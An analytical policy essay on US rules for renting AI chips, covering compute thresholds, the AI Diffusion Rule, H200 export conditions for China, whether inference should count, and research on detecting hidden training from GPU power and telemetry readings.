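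Unlike TPP, the order's cluster threshold doesn't account for bit length, so it equals 20,000 GB200 GPUs if the regulator means 8-bit operations and 40,000 if it means 16-bit ones. ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwells, if they were all in one building and as fast as the GPUs in the table, would have been well over the 8-bit threshold and just under the 16-bit one. A cluster that performs 10^20 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 800 million, about 67 times the threshold BIS chose in 2026.

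### What each threshold requires the provider to know

A provider can tell from the contract alone whether a rental exceeds a capacity threshold, and the answer stays the same throughout the rental.

A run threshold is harder to apply because the total number of operations depends on the customer's work. AI companies tend to keep secret the two quantities in the rule of thumb, parameters and training data. But the provider can calculate an upper limit by multiplying the speed of the chips by the length of the rental. Five hundred GB200 GPUs running at full speed for a year with 8-bit numbers perform at most 7.9 × 10^25 operations, so a provider renting them out for that long can be sure, without questioning the customer, that nothing reportable happens on them.

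Above that limit, a provider has to know how the customer used the operations. The retailer in the table could use 10^26 operations in two years of recommending shoes. A lab could divide the same total among twenty medium-sized models, none of them reportable, or use it all on one. Even if a provider could tell training from inference, it would still have to know where one run ends and another begins. CSET pointed out that a developer may train a model several times, and that worrying capabilities may appear only in the last round. The proposal's definition of a training run, "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", does not settle how to add up the rounds, or how to treat a customer who downloads a finished model and trains it further, when most of the operations took place years earlier on somebody else's machines.

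A run threshold is more trouble, but it doesn't affect customers like the retailer. Developers can avoid both kinds of threshold by splitting up their training. CSET noted that they can spread a run over several data centers or several providers, so that the total at each one stays within the threshold. The order made it easier to avoid the cluster threshold this way because it counted each data center separately.

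### The objections

Commerce never issued a final rule, so it never answered the comments on its 2024 proposal. BIS's only replies on record are in the proposal's preamble, which responds to 21 comments from 2021. Those comments were about the identity checks and did not yet discuss training runs.

Some objections concerned privacy. Providers would have had to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses they logged in from, and keep these records for two years after an account closed. Commenters asked how this would fit with European and Californian data protection law. Commerce replied that it had tried to keep the proposal consistent with those laws, which it said either did not protect the information or made exemptions for collecting it. It also decided not to require national identification numbers and proposed limits on who could see the records.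 The reply did little to answer the legal question, and it did not address the training reports, which would have given the government the size and timing of a customer's most valuable project.

In 2021, some commenters asked Commerce to interpret the category of covered IaaS providers as broadly as possible, while others wanted to exclude companies that sell only finished software or development tools. Commerce took its definition of IaaS from the 2021 order and called it "expansive". The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition, 2024), a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, thought the definition hopelessly vague and said it could be read to cover virtually any online service that lets users enter information. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, however, concluded that the rule would apply to a comparatively narrow set of companies, such as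 the largest cloud providers and certain data center operators.

The law firm has the better case on the wording of the definition, because a customer who types into a web form is not running its own software. But Commerce undermined that wording in the preamble, where it counted content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors, and domain name resolution, which looks up the numerical address behind a web address, as IaaS. Customers of these services do not run their own software on the provider's machines in any ordinary sense. If the services are IaaS anyway, it is hard to tell what the definition excludes.

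The loose definition of the service would hardly have mattered for the training reports. Nobody trains a large model on a domain name service, and a threshold of 10^26 operations would have excluded almost every account in the world, whatever kind of service it used. The definition mattered for the identity checks, which had no threshold and applied to every foreign customer, including those on a free trial.

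Wilson Sonsini observed that providers themselves would have to determine whether a customer might be training a covered model. CSET had already explained that this would be difficult, because developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it and deliberately tried to make it misbehave, and a company that only rents out the machines knows less than they do. Commerce seems to have recognized the difficulty, since it asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training such a model, but it did not propose any itself.

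Later events best support the objection about competitors abroad. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, by Feldgoise and Dohmen, supported the identity checks but urged BIS not to start monitoring AI models until allied countries had agreed to matching rules. Otherwise, a customer who disliked the reports could rent from a company outside the United States. CSET had already mentioned one such company, the Indian firm Yotta, which had ordered 16,000 H100s. Indosat later became another, and no duty on American cloud providers would have revealed its rental to INF.

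### The run threshold and the models of 2026

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Many used considerably fewer. The total includes the later stages of training as well as pre-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's very largest models could have used more, because the claim covers only "most" of the models.

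If a foreign lab had trained these models on rented American machines, the provider would not have had to report most of them. The top one or two might still have exceeded the order's threshold.

The reason is algorithmic progress, which Kaplan considers the main source of recent gains in what models can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. If the number needed falls by a factor of g each year, a model that took C operations at the start takes C/g^t after t years. If g is 3, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026. The Chinese lab in the table, which needed eight months to train the original, could then train an equally capable model in nine days. A fixed threshold would therefore miss much more capable models in 2026 than in 2023.

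Faster chips have the opposite effect. A cluster that performs 10^20 8-bit operations per second takes about 50,000 H100 GPUs but only 20,000 GB200s, and as hardware improves, more ordinary companies will rent that much capacity. Any fixed threshold, whether for capacity or for training runs, will eventually cover customers who don't concern the government and miss models that do. Commerce sensibly planned to publish the number separately and revise it. It would still have faced the choice CSET described, because lowering the number to keep up with better algorithms brings in more runs than anyone can review.

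A limit could be based on a model's performance instead of the computation used to train it. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. A better algorithm lowers the loss, so a limit on loss would account for algorithmic progress without being updated, but it wouldn't count whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning afterward. A cloud provider couldn't use such a limit because only the developer can measure the loss, though the provider can at least estimate how many operations its chips have performed.

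### What became of the proposal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. A White House notice (2025) records the revocation and lists his own Order 13984 with no mention of it being revoked. The training reports therefore lost their legal basis, while the order behind the identity checks remained in place. In March 2025 AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, still listed the reporting rule as proposed and not enacted, and no provider ever had to file a report under it.

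Some of the tasks in Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in 2026, resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The new order expands voluntary government oversight of the most advanced models but does not require licenses.

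## Conditions on remote users in chip export licenses, 2025–2026

While Commerce's 2024 proposal on training reports was still pending, BIS tried another way to influence rentals. BIS can allow a shipment of controlled chips to a data center on the condition that the data center makes certain promises about its future customers. The rental itself then needs no license, and BIS does not have to withdraw its 2009 opinion. BIS included such conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it never enforced, and in a January 2026 rule on selling certain chips to China.

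### The buyer's certificate

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send chips in the strictest part of entry 3A090, or computers containing them, anywhere in the world. Exceptions removed the requirement for many ordinary sales. The broadest exception was for buyers located and headquartered in the United States or in 18 partner countries and territories, such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan. The buyer, the company that would own the chips, had to sign a certificate once, before its first shipment.

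In the certificate, the buyer agreed not to provide IaaS for training certain models to any company whose location, headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed places, unless BIS gave permission. The models were those covered by a new control on model weights, roughly closed models that took at least 10^26 operations to train. The buyer also agreed not to hand the chips themselves to such companies.

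Poland and India were not on the list, so the promise covered their labs as well as Chinese ones. But it restricted only the largest training runs and put no limit on renting chips for inference. An operator in Japan could have rented 1,000 GPUs to the Chinese retailer in the table of six customers. It could also have rented 2,304 GPUs to the Chinese AI lab, as long as the lab spent less than about eight months training any one model.

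In BIS's explanation of the rule, the buyer promises not to provide access "sufficient to train" such a model, but the wording in the certificate is access "for training" one. The retailer's chips could perform 10^26 operations in 19 months, so a two-year lease might have broken the promise as BIS explained it, but not as the certificate worded it. The certificate's wording would have raised the same difficulties as the 2024 proposal, because an operator would have had to find out what its customers were doing.

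The definition of the models could also shift, because it excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best openly published model. As open models improved, the limit could have risen above 10^26 operations, and operators would have had to track those improvements to know what they had promised.

### What the numbers counted

The rule set several limits in TPP, which counted only the chips that a company or country acquired, not those that a customer rented.

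| TPP | What it counted | In GB200 GPUs | What happened at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200,000 | One shipment under the exception for small amounts | 80 | The seller had to notify BIS beforehand |
| 26,900,000 | Everything one parent company received under that exception in a calendar year | 672 | The exception ran out |
| 253,000,000 | Everything one buyer received under the exception for partner countries | 6,325 | The seller had to send BIS the buyer's certificate |
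| 790,000,000 | Chips licensed from 2025 to 2027 to a country that was neither a partner nor in Group D:5 | 19,750 | BIS would refuse further licenses |
| 633,000,000, rising to 5,064,000,000 in 2027 | Chips that one approved "national" operator had installed in one country | 15,825, rising to 126,600 | The operator could install no more |

The exception for small amounts was open to buyers unless they were located or headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country. The annual limit of 26,900,000 TPP applied to a buyer's combined purchases from all sellers. BIS defined the recipient as the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. BIS reasoned that such quantities were "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models", so sales unrelated to those models could go ahead as long as BIS received notice of them.

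The arithmetic supports BIS, at least for a single year's purchases. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 672 GB200 GPUs take about two years and four months to perform 10^26 8-bit operations. But the allowance renewed every January. A company that bought its full allowance in December, once in each of the next two years, and again the following January would have owned more than INF's 2,304 GPUs after 25 months without applying for a license.

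In the certificate for this exception, the buyer confirmed that it was within the limit and would not pass the chips on to prohibited users or uses. The certificate did not mention renting the chips out (IaaS). A company in Jakarta could have bought 672 GPUs and rented all of them to a Chinese lab.

Buyers in partner countries had to sign their certificate however little they bought. The 253,000,000 threshold determined only whether the seller had to send the certificate to BIS, and purchases counted toward it with no time limit. BIS did not explain why it chose that figure, but a cluster of that size could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three months, so BIS would have learned from the certificates roughly which owners had enough capacity to rent out for frontier training.

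This part was also loosely drafted. One paragraph of the exception required sellers to submit the certificate in every case, but a later one required it only for buyers who reached the threshold. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes the threshold in one place as the size of a shipment and in another as a total for orders to one recipient.

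### Approved data centers

The total TPP of ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwells would have far exceeded the 790 million that the rule allowed for all of Malaysia. An operator that wanted so many chips could apply for "validated end user" status, which would let it receive them without separate licenses.

Companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could get "universal" approval, which let them build data centers almost anywhere outside Group D:5 and Macau. They could put no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside the listed places, and no more than 7 percent in any one unlisted country. Other companies could get "national" approval for one country at a time. BIS set the national limits to keep these operators about a year behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

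Approved operators had stricter duties than buyers who signed the ordinary certificate. They could not train a covered model, "in whole or in part", as IaaS for a company headquartered outside the listed places. The words "in part" covered a lab that splits a training run across four sites, although an operator that owns one site may not know about the other three. The 2024 proposal had not settled how to treat further training. BIS decided that operators could fine-tune a covered model if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations in its original training.

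BIS did not restrict hosted model APIs or IaaS used for inference, and stated that it would prohibit them only if it also placed equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States. If Aolani had gained approval, it could have rented chips to ByteDance to run Dola, but not to train a successor that took 10^26 operations.

Operators had to make sure nobody used the chips to support Chinese military or intelligence bodies, or abuses such as censorship and unlawful surveillance. This duty covered both training and inference, whatever the amount of compute. Operators also had to log usage, keep records for five years and open them to BIS. National operators, but not universal operators, had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers when they applied and a list of current customers every six months.

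BIS recognized that one company may own a building while others own, operate or use the chips inside. The owner of the chips had to apply, and any other company that operated them also needed approval. Megaspeed, for example, would have had to apply, while Bridge Data Centers, which only provided the space, might have had to supply written assurances.

None of these duties took effect in practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, and on May 13 BIS announced it was rescinding the rule. According to Miller & Chevalier (2026), BIS then had a policy of not enforcing the rule, but by mid-2026 it had still not formally removed it from the regulations.

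### The chip makers' objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade group for American chip companies, objected in its comments that the rule covered a vast array of mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". BIS had claimed that the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology.

The association was right about the license requirement, which applied even to a single chip. A Brazilian university buying eight GPUs would have needed an exception, and could have used the one for small amounts only if it signed a certificate for the seller to send to BIS. It would also have had to buy directly, because the exception did not cover sales through distributors, which many small customers probably use. BIS wanted sellers to know who would end up with the chips. The association answered that the manufacturer of a data center system usually knows this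 anyway, because it has to understand the customer's needs to supply the right equipment.

The association also called the limit of 26,900,000 TPP outdated, because the TPP of some of its members' products had nearly quadrupled in two years. Faster chips do not by themselves make a TPP limit stricter, since the buyer gets the same computing power from fewer chips. The complaint makes more sense as a claim that ordinary customers want more computing power every year. BIS's figures give that claim some support, since its limits for national operators rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027 to keep up with the growth of AI clusters, while the limit for small amounts stayed the same.

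### H200-class chips for China

In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of NVIDIA's H200 and a comparable AMD chip in return for 25 percent of the proceeds, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS carried this out with a rule of January 15, 2026, which replaced the presumption of denial for such licenses with case-by-case review. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which excludes the GB200 GPU, whose TPP is 40,000.

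The new policy applies only to chips sent from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese cloud company wants the same chips for a data center in Japan, BIS still reviews the application under a presumption of denial. Pillsbury notes that chips made abroad, as most are, would have to enter the United States before they could go to China.

Since the buyers are in China, the conditions on remote use cannot exclude Chinese customers in general. They are meant to keep out the military and other users that the EAR already restrict. To qualify for case-by-case review, BIS requires the license applicant to do the following about remote use:

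- Confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons purposes, and that no military or military-intelligence user, company on the Entity List or party under certain sanctions will get remote access to them.
- Obtain a description of the buyer's "Know Your Customer" procedures for keeping prohibited users out, and submit it to BIS.
- Give BIS a list of "any intended" remote IaaS users with a location, headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.
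- If the buyer or end user provides IaaS, verify that it or its IaaS customers will observe the ban on prohibited users, will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed on the license or without BIS's authorization, and will not give a prohibited user remote access, even indirectly, to "any algorithm trained on" the chips.
- Describe the physical security at the buyer's site.

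BIS adds in its explanation that the receiving facility must "manage and limit" IaaS, including training and inference, to prevent unauthorized access. Other conditions apply to the chips themselves. For example, an American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the total TPP of a product sent to China may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received.

The requirement to list remote users has no minimum amount of use. A start-up in Hangzhou that plans to rent one H200 for an afternoon must be listed, and so must a German carmaker's subsidiary in Shanghai, because being located in China is enough. A Chinese cloud company might have to name nearly all the customers it expects to use the chips. BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. Pillsbury called the requirements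 "onerous", which seems more accurate.

Even a complete list would soon go out of date, because it covers the users the buyer intends to serve at the time of application and the conditions include no procedure for adding customers who sign up later. BIS could still include such a procedure in an individual license.

The condition on model weights raises another problem. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which seems to transfer them to undisclosed users. BIS had specified in the AI Diffusion Rule that an approved data center's duties did not prevent intentional publication, but the January 2026 conditions contain no such exemption.

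The last part of the IaaS condition covers more than rented chips. Suppose a Chinese company trains a chatbot on H200s and offers it through an API. A military unit that uses the chatbot would not appear on the list of IaaS users, but the company would still have to deny the unit access.

### The case for and against relying on buyers

BIS can already set conditions on buyers because it has the power to refuse a chip's export. It doesn't need to treat a rental as an export or wait for Congress to do so.

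The promise also comes from the data center, which is best placed to keep it. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that remote use falls outside "semiconductor companies' ability to control". A data center knows who its paying customers are, and it has a reason to check them as long as it wants more chips.

That reason is weaker for an operator that already has all the chips it needs, and it competes with the rent each new tenant would bring in. The Malaysian data center that asked its Chinese customer to sign through a local company knew who the customer was and would probably have signed a certificate just as readily. In the January 2026 rule, BIS relies on the seller to verify the buyer's conduct but allows it to do so "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", which in practice may mean asking the buyer.

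More seriously, conditions bind only buyers who need BIS's permission. Because BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, INF's racks went to Jakarta without a license or a promise about IaaS, and a similar rule issued later could not have added that promise. The January 2026 conditions cover only H200-class chips sent to China. They may therefore put a Chinese lab that rents H200s in Shanghai on a US government list of remote users, but they would not cover the lab's rental of much faster Blackwells in Malaysia.

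BIS could have closed part of this gap by requiring licenses for more sales, but chips already in data centers would still have carried no conditions. The control it adopted in November 2026, when it formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, also covers changes in a chip's use after the original export. According to Morrison Foerster, the control applies even if the company that now has the chip took no part in the original sale.

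## The May 2025 guidance and whether inference counts

Once BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, data centers no longer had to promise not to train large models for Chinese companies. BIS's two-page *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) filled part of the gap by explaining when a company that rents out controlled chips, or supplies them to someone who does, may need a license under existing end-use controls. That depends on whether the customer is training a model and what the model is for, regardless of the number of chips.

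### When training needs a license

BIS called the statement an update to its earlier advisory opinions, but it did not go so far as to call a rental an export. Instead it listed three activities that may need a license:

- A company ships controlled chips to an IaaS provider, or passes them on abroad, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for a party headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau.
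- Somebody transfers chips that an IaaS provider already has, knowing that the new user will train models for such a party. A "transfer" includes a change in who uses the chips or what for, even if they stay in the same rack.
- A US person provides support, or performs any contract, service or employment, knowing that this will or may assist such training.

The license requirement applies only if the company also knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

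The work has to be training, which a footnote describes as giving a model large amounts of data and using optimization algorithms to judge and improve its output. The definition has no minimum number of operations, parameters or chips, so it covers a start-up fine-tuning an existing model on eight GPUs as well as a lab building a new one on thousands.

The training must be for, or on behalf of, a party headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau, regardless of who signs the contract. The Chinese developer that rented servers through a Malaysian company with three local directors would therefore have met this condition, and the data center knew who the developer was.

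The purpose condition is the narrowest. Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. In the EAR, military intelligence means the intelligence and reconnaissance organizations of the armed forces. The statement therefore does not cover other military uses, such as a model that schedules an army's supply trucks.

Finally, the company must know, in the EAR's broad sense of the word, both that the training is for such a party and what the model will be used for.

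Together, these conditions burden ordinary cloud customers less than any other trigger considered so far. The retailer could rent GPUs without triggering a license requirement, and so could the German carmaker, however many it rented. The Chinese AI lab could also train on all 2,304 of its GPUs without a license, as long as nobody involved knew of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. But the start-up's provider might need a license for just eight GPUs if it knew the start-up was training a model to design nerve agents.

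The statement is also lenient toward most of the customers the government worries about. Aivres knew that INF would use the racks it sold to Indosat, so it could have known that the racks would train models for a Chinese company. Even then, Aivres would have needed a license under the statement only if it also knew that the models were for weapons or military intelligence, and INF says it does no military research. ByteDance's planned rental from Aolani probably wouldn't require a license under the same test either.

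The condition about US persons is the broadest, because it can apply even when no chip moves and the chips aren't controlled. An American cloud company that knowingly helped a Chinese military-intelligence unit train a model on old, uncontrolled chips would need a license. But Indosat and Aolani are not American companies, so they could avoid this condition in the way CSET described in 2024.

### A warning wider than the rule

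Lawyers disagreed somewhat about how much the guidance changed. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded* notes that the documents BIS published that month are not official rules. Crowell & Moring places the three activities under existing prohibitions on what US persons may do and on supplying military intelligence. An article on the legal site Mondaq, *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*, goes further, arguing that the guidance itself gives exporters the "knowledge" that can trigger a license requirement.

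That argument seems too strong for the policy statement. BIS found that access to chips for training "has the potential" to help weapons programs and military intelligence. Someone who has read that finding still has no reason to think a particular retailer's model will probably do so. But the guidance does make it harder to ignore warning signs about a particular customer. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the result as higher expectations of due diligence.

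A companion document on smuggling risks advised extra checks on data centers of 10 megawatts or more, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. This is the closest the guidance comes to a threshold, but it is based on the building's power supply and only calls for sellers to ask more questions.

Foreign operators had another reason for caution, because BIS said it could add a foreign party to the Entity List even if the party had broken no rule. Training models for a Chinese company was enough if those models "could support" weapons or military intelligence. Almost any good language model could support military intelligence, since it can translate and summarize documents. An operator on the list would lose access to American chips, and therefore its business, so this threat may have mattered more than the license requirement. Hughes Hubbard, in *BIS Lays Groundwork for More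 High Probability Based Enforcement*, interprets the statement as aimed especially at foreign data centers that Chinese clients might use.

The policy statement does not mention inference, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS issued a warning with it about the use of American chips for "training and inference of Chinese AI models". BIS thus warned providers about both uses but explained what it expected of them only for training. The underlying prohibition still applies to selling chips to an IaaS provider so that a military-intelligence unit can run a finished model on them, because it covers any use for such a unit. A rule that does not depend on a military purpose has to specify whether it covers inference, because that determines which ordinary rentals need a license. The November 2026 rule covers both training and inference,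 with an exemption for recommender systems.

### The case for covering only training

A training run leaves the customer with a model it can keep. The Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia took the model's parameters home and could then run the model on any chips they could get. If a government later cuts off the rental, it cannot take the model back. Cutting off a customer that rents chips for inference has an immediate effect, because the customer cannot run its model or get new results unless it finds other chips. The customer still keeps its earlier results, which may include a list of software vulnerabilities or a weapon design.

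The other argument concerns ordinary customers. A bank that runs a chatbot or a hospital that uses AI to read scans needs AI chips almost entirely for inference, on models that somebody else trained. There are many such customers. The research group Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The estimate does not show what everybody else used their compute for, but few of them can have been training frontier models.

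A rule limited to training would still cover some of what these customers do. The retailer has to retrain its recommendation model as products and tastes change, and a bank might adjust a downloaded model to its own documents. Both count as training under BIS's definition. To exempt them, the rule would need a limit based on purpose or a threshold like the 10^26 operations in BIS's certificate in the AI Diffusion Rule.

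### The case for covering inference too

Modern training includes inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a large number of tasks, which is inference. A program or another model then scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

A rough calculation shows how much of the arithmetic this can take. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training token consists of two for the forward pass, in which the model processes the token, and four for the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. Generating a token needs only a forward pass, so it takes about two. If the developer learns once from a fraction f of the tokens the model generates, then inference makes up this share of the total:

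2 / (2 + 6f)

If a developer trains a model on every token the model generates, generation accounts for 25 percent of the computation. That share rises to 57 percent if the developer keeps a quarter of the tokens for training, and to 77 percent if it keeps a tenth. Generation's share of chip time is usually higher still, because chips spend much of generation waiting for memory. These figures are illustrations, and developers rarely publish the real ones.

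Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, raises the same problem more sharply. If the generating model has ten times as many parameters as the model being trained, generating a token takes 20 operations for every 6 needed to train on it. A Chinese lab could generate the data on rented GPUs in Malaysia and train on it using its own chips in Shanghai. Under the wording of the May 2025 statement, the Malaysian provider would not be training a model, although an American who knowingly helped might still be assisting the training.

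Inference can also substitute for better training. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem and its user can check answers automatically, for example by testing whether a program breaks into a computer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. The gain is smaller in practice because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but a customer with enough chips can still get results from a mediocre model that would otherwise require a better one.

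A customer may not need to train anything. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights had been only four months behind the best closed ones. A military unit that downloads such a model can use it to look for vulnerabilities or sort through intercepted messages, and a rule on training would never apply to it. It needs enough chips to run many copies. The number of chips matters more as companies use models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, because it determines how many agents can work at once.

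Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory manufacturers ship for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once, or billions based on efficient open models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a given amount of compute could run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A limit on rented compute that includes inference would therefore allow more agents every year unless BIS lowered it.

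### How AI companies divide their compute

Both sides can cite figures on how much compute goes to each activity, but the figures don't fully support either side. Most come from press reports that Epoch AI collected. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI counts $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts the company's 2025 split at roughly half and half. Epoch AI also has 2025 figures for Anthropic, with the inference figure calculated from a reported profit margin. The newest figures come from Anthropic's IPO filing, as reported by Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

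| Company and period | Research and training | Inference for customers | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | The smaller part | Less than a third |

The claim that inference is most of ordinary use therefore holds for companies that use AI, but not for the two leading companies that develop it. These two have not shifted steadily from training to inference either. OpenAI's inference share rose between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's seems to have fallen between 2025 and early 2026, although the figures come from different kinds of accounts. The inference share may rise again, since Epoch AI finds that customers' demand for tokens is growing much faster than the supply.

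The figures also divide compute by purpose, whereas a rule on training would have to divide it by activity. "Research and training" includes experiments, tests of finished models, synthetic data generation and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, and much of this is inference. The training run that produces the released model is only a small part. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took about 12 percent of the Chinese developer MiniMax's research compute in 2025, excluding the runs for its Hailuo video models, and that OpenAI's share was similar. A rule that covered only the final run would miss most of what a lab does with rented chips, while one that covered every run, including small experiments, would cover much more but require someone to find them all.

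The case for covering inference looks stronger in 2026 than it did when BIS wrote the policy statement, mainly because good open models mean many users no longer need to train their own. The best argument against covering inference is still the effect on ordinary customers. A threshold can exempt small customers without anyone monitoring what they run. But a large company that only runs finished models would need either a training-only rule or a specific exemption, and both require someone to know what the chips are doing.

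### Telling training from inference without reading customer data

A customer's work leaves physical traces that a provider can measure from outside. Training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference because it also includes a backward pass and a parameter update. When many chips train one model, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second, so their power use rises and falls together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara et al., 2025) suggests looking for large numbers of chips, steady use near full speed and the communication patterns typical of large training runs. A provider could take the measurements at the chips or at the network switches between them.

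*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the study closest to a cloud provider's situation. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already report, such as power, temperature, memory use and traffic to and from the chip, once a second. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a random forest, a classifier in which hundreds of simple decision trees vote on the answer.

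The classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2 percent accuracy. It correctly identified 98.9 percent of training workloads and mislabeled about 3 percent of other workloads as training. It was also more than 99 percent accurate on GPU types that were not in its training data when users did not disguise their workloads, so a provider would not need to develop a new classifier for every new chip.

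With an error rate of 3 percent, a provider with many customers could still wrongly flag a lot of them. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, 50 of whom train models, and the classifier is wrong equally often about both groups. It would correctly flag about 49 of the 50, but also about 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of the flagged customers would not be training models. Rahman and Tajdari note that a provider can set the classifier to wrongly flag fewer customers, but it would then miss more training.

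They also tested customers who disguise training as something else. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. Its detection rate averaged about 95 percent against disguises it had not seen, excluding those designed with knowledge of how it worked. Against those, the rate fell to between 43 and 87 percent. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of it. This is encouraging because any rental large enough to concern BIS involves many GPUs. But the largest machines in the study had only eight, and training by a lab renting 2,304 GPUs might be easier or harder to detect.

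The readings are useful only if the customer cannot alter them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the provider's underlying software. This is true of many virtual machines, but on bare-metal servers the customer also controls the operating system and could report false readings.

An external meter avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The best clue was a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's parameters.

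The researchers used another 680 recordings to test four disguises, each time training the classifier without the disguise being tested. It caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth, which hides small updates among a lot of real inference, only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for the dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent. All these results come from one chip in one machine.

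Gargiulo and Kulp found that disguise also slows training, by 28 to 69 percent with their methods. To finish on time, a customer would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips, which would bring it closer to any threshold on the amount it rents.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's supply current while it did the work the customer had declared, such as reading prompts and generating text, then looked for anything that didn't match. This method doesn't require teaching a classifier what training looks like. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Because it needs no examples of disguised training, a customer gains less from inventing a new disguise.

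The method depends heavily on the original recording. When Kimpson left a kind of declared work out of the recording, the alarm went off almost constantly during that work, so the fault was obvious. When training got into the recordings used to set the alarm's sensitivity, the system failed silently. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 of honest work was enough to make it miss one of the disguises. The method would suit a customer that promises to run one chatbot for a year better than a start-up that changes its software every week, since any new program might look suspicious.

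Metering a whole building would be cheaper than metering every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a program that looks for the regular rise and fall in a facility's power use caused by a large training run, and tracks that pattern as it speeds up or slows down. With two or more readings a second, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Only one of the eight disguises they tried hid much of the training. The most effective version of it concealed up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but the program still caught 87 percent of the disguised runs over a whole day. In small training experiments, this version nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result, and a less effective version needed 267 percent more compute.

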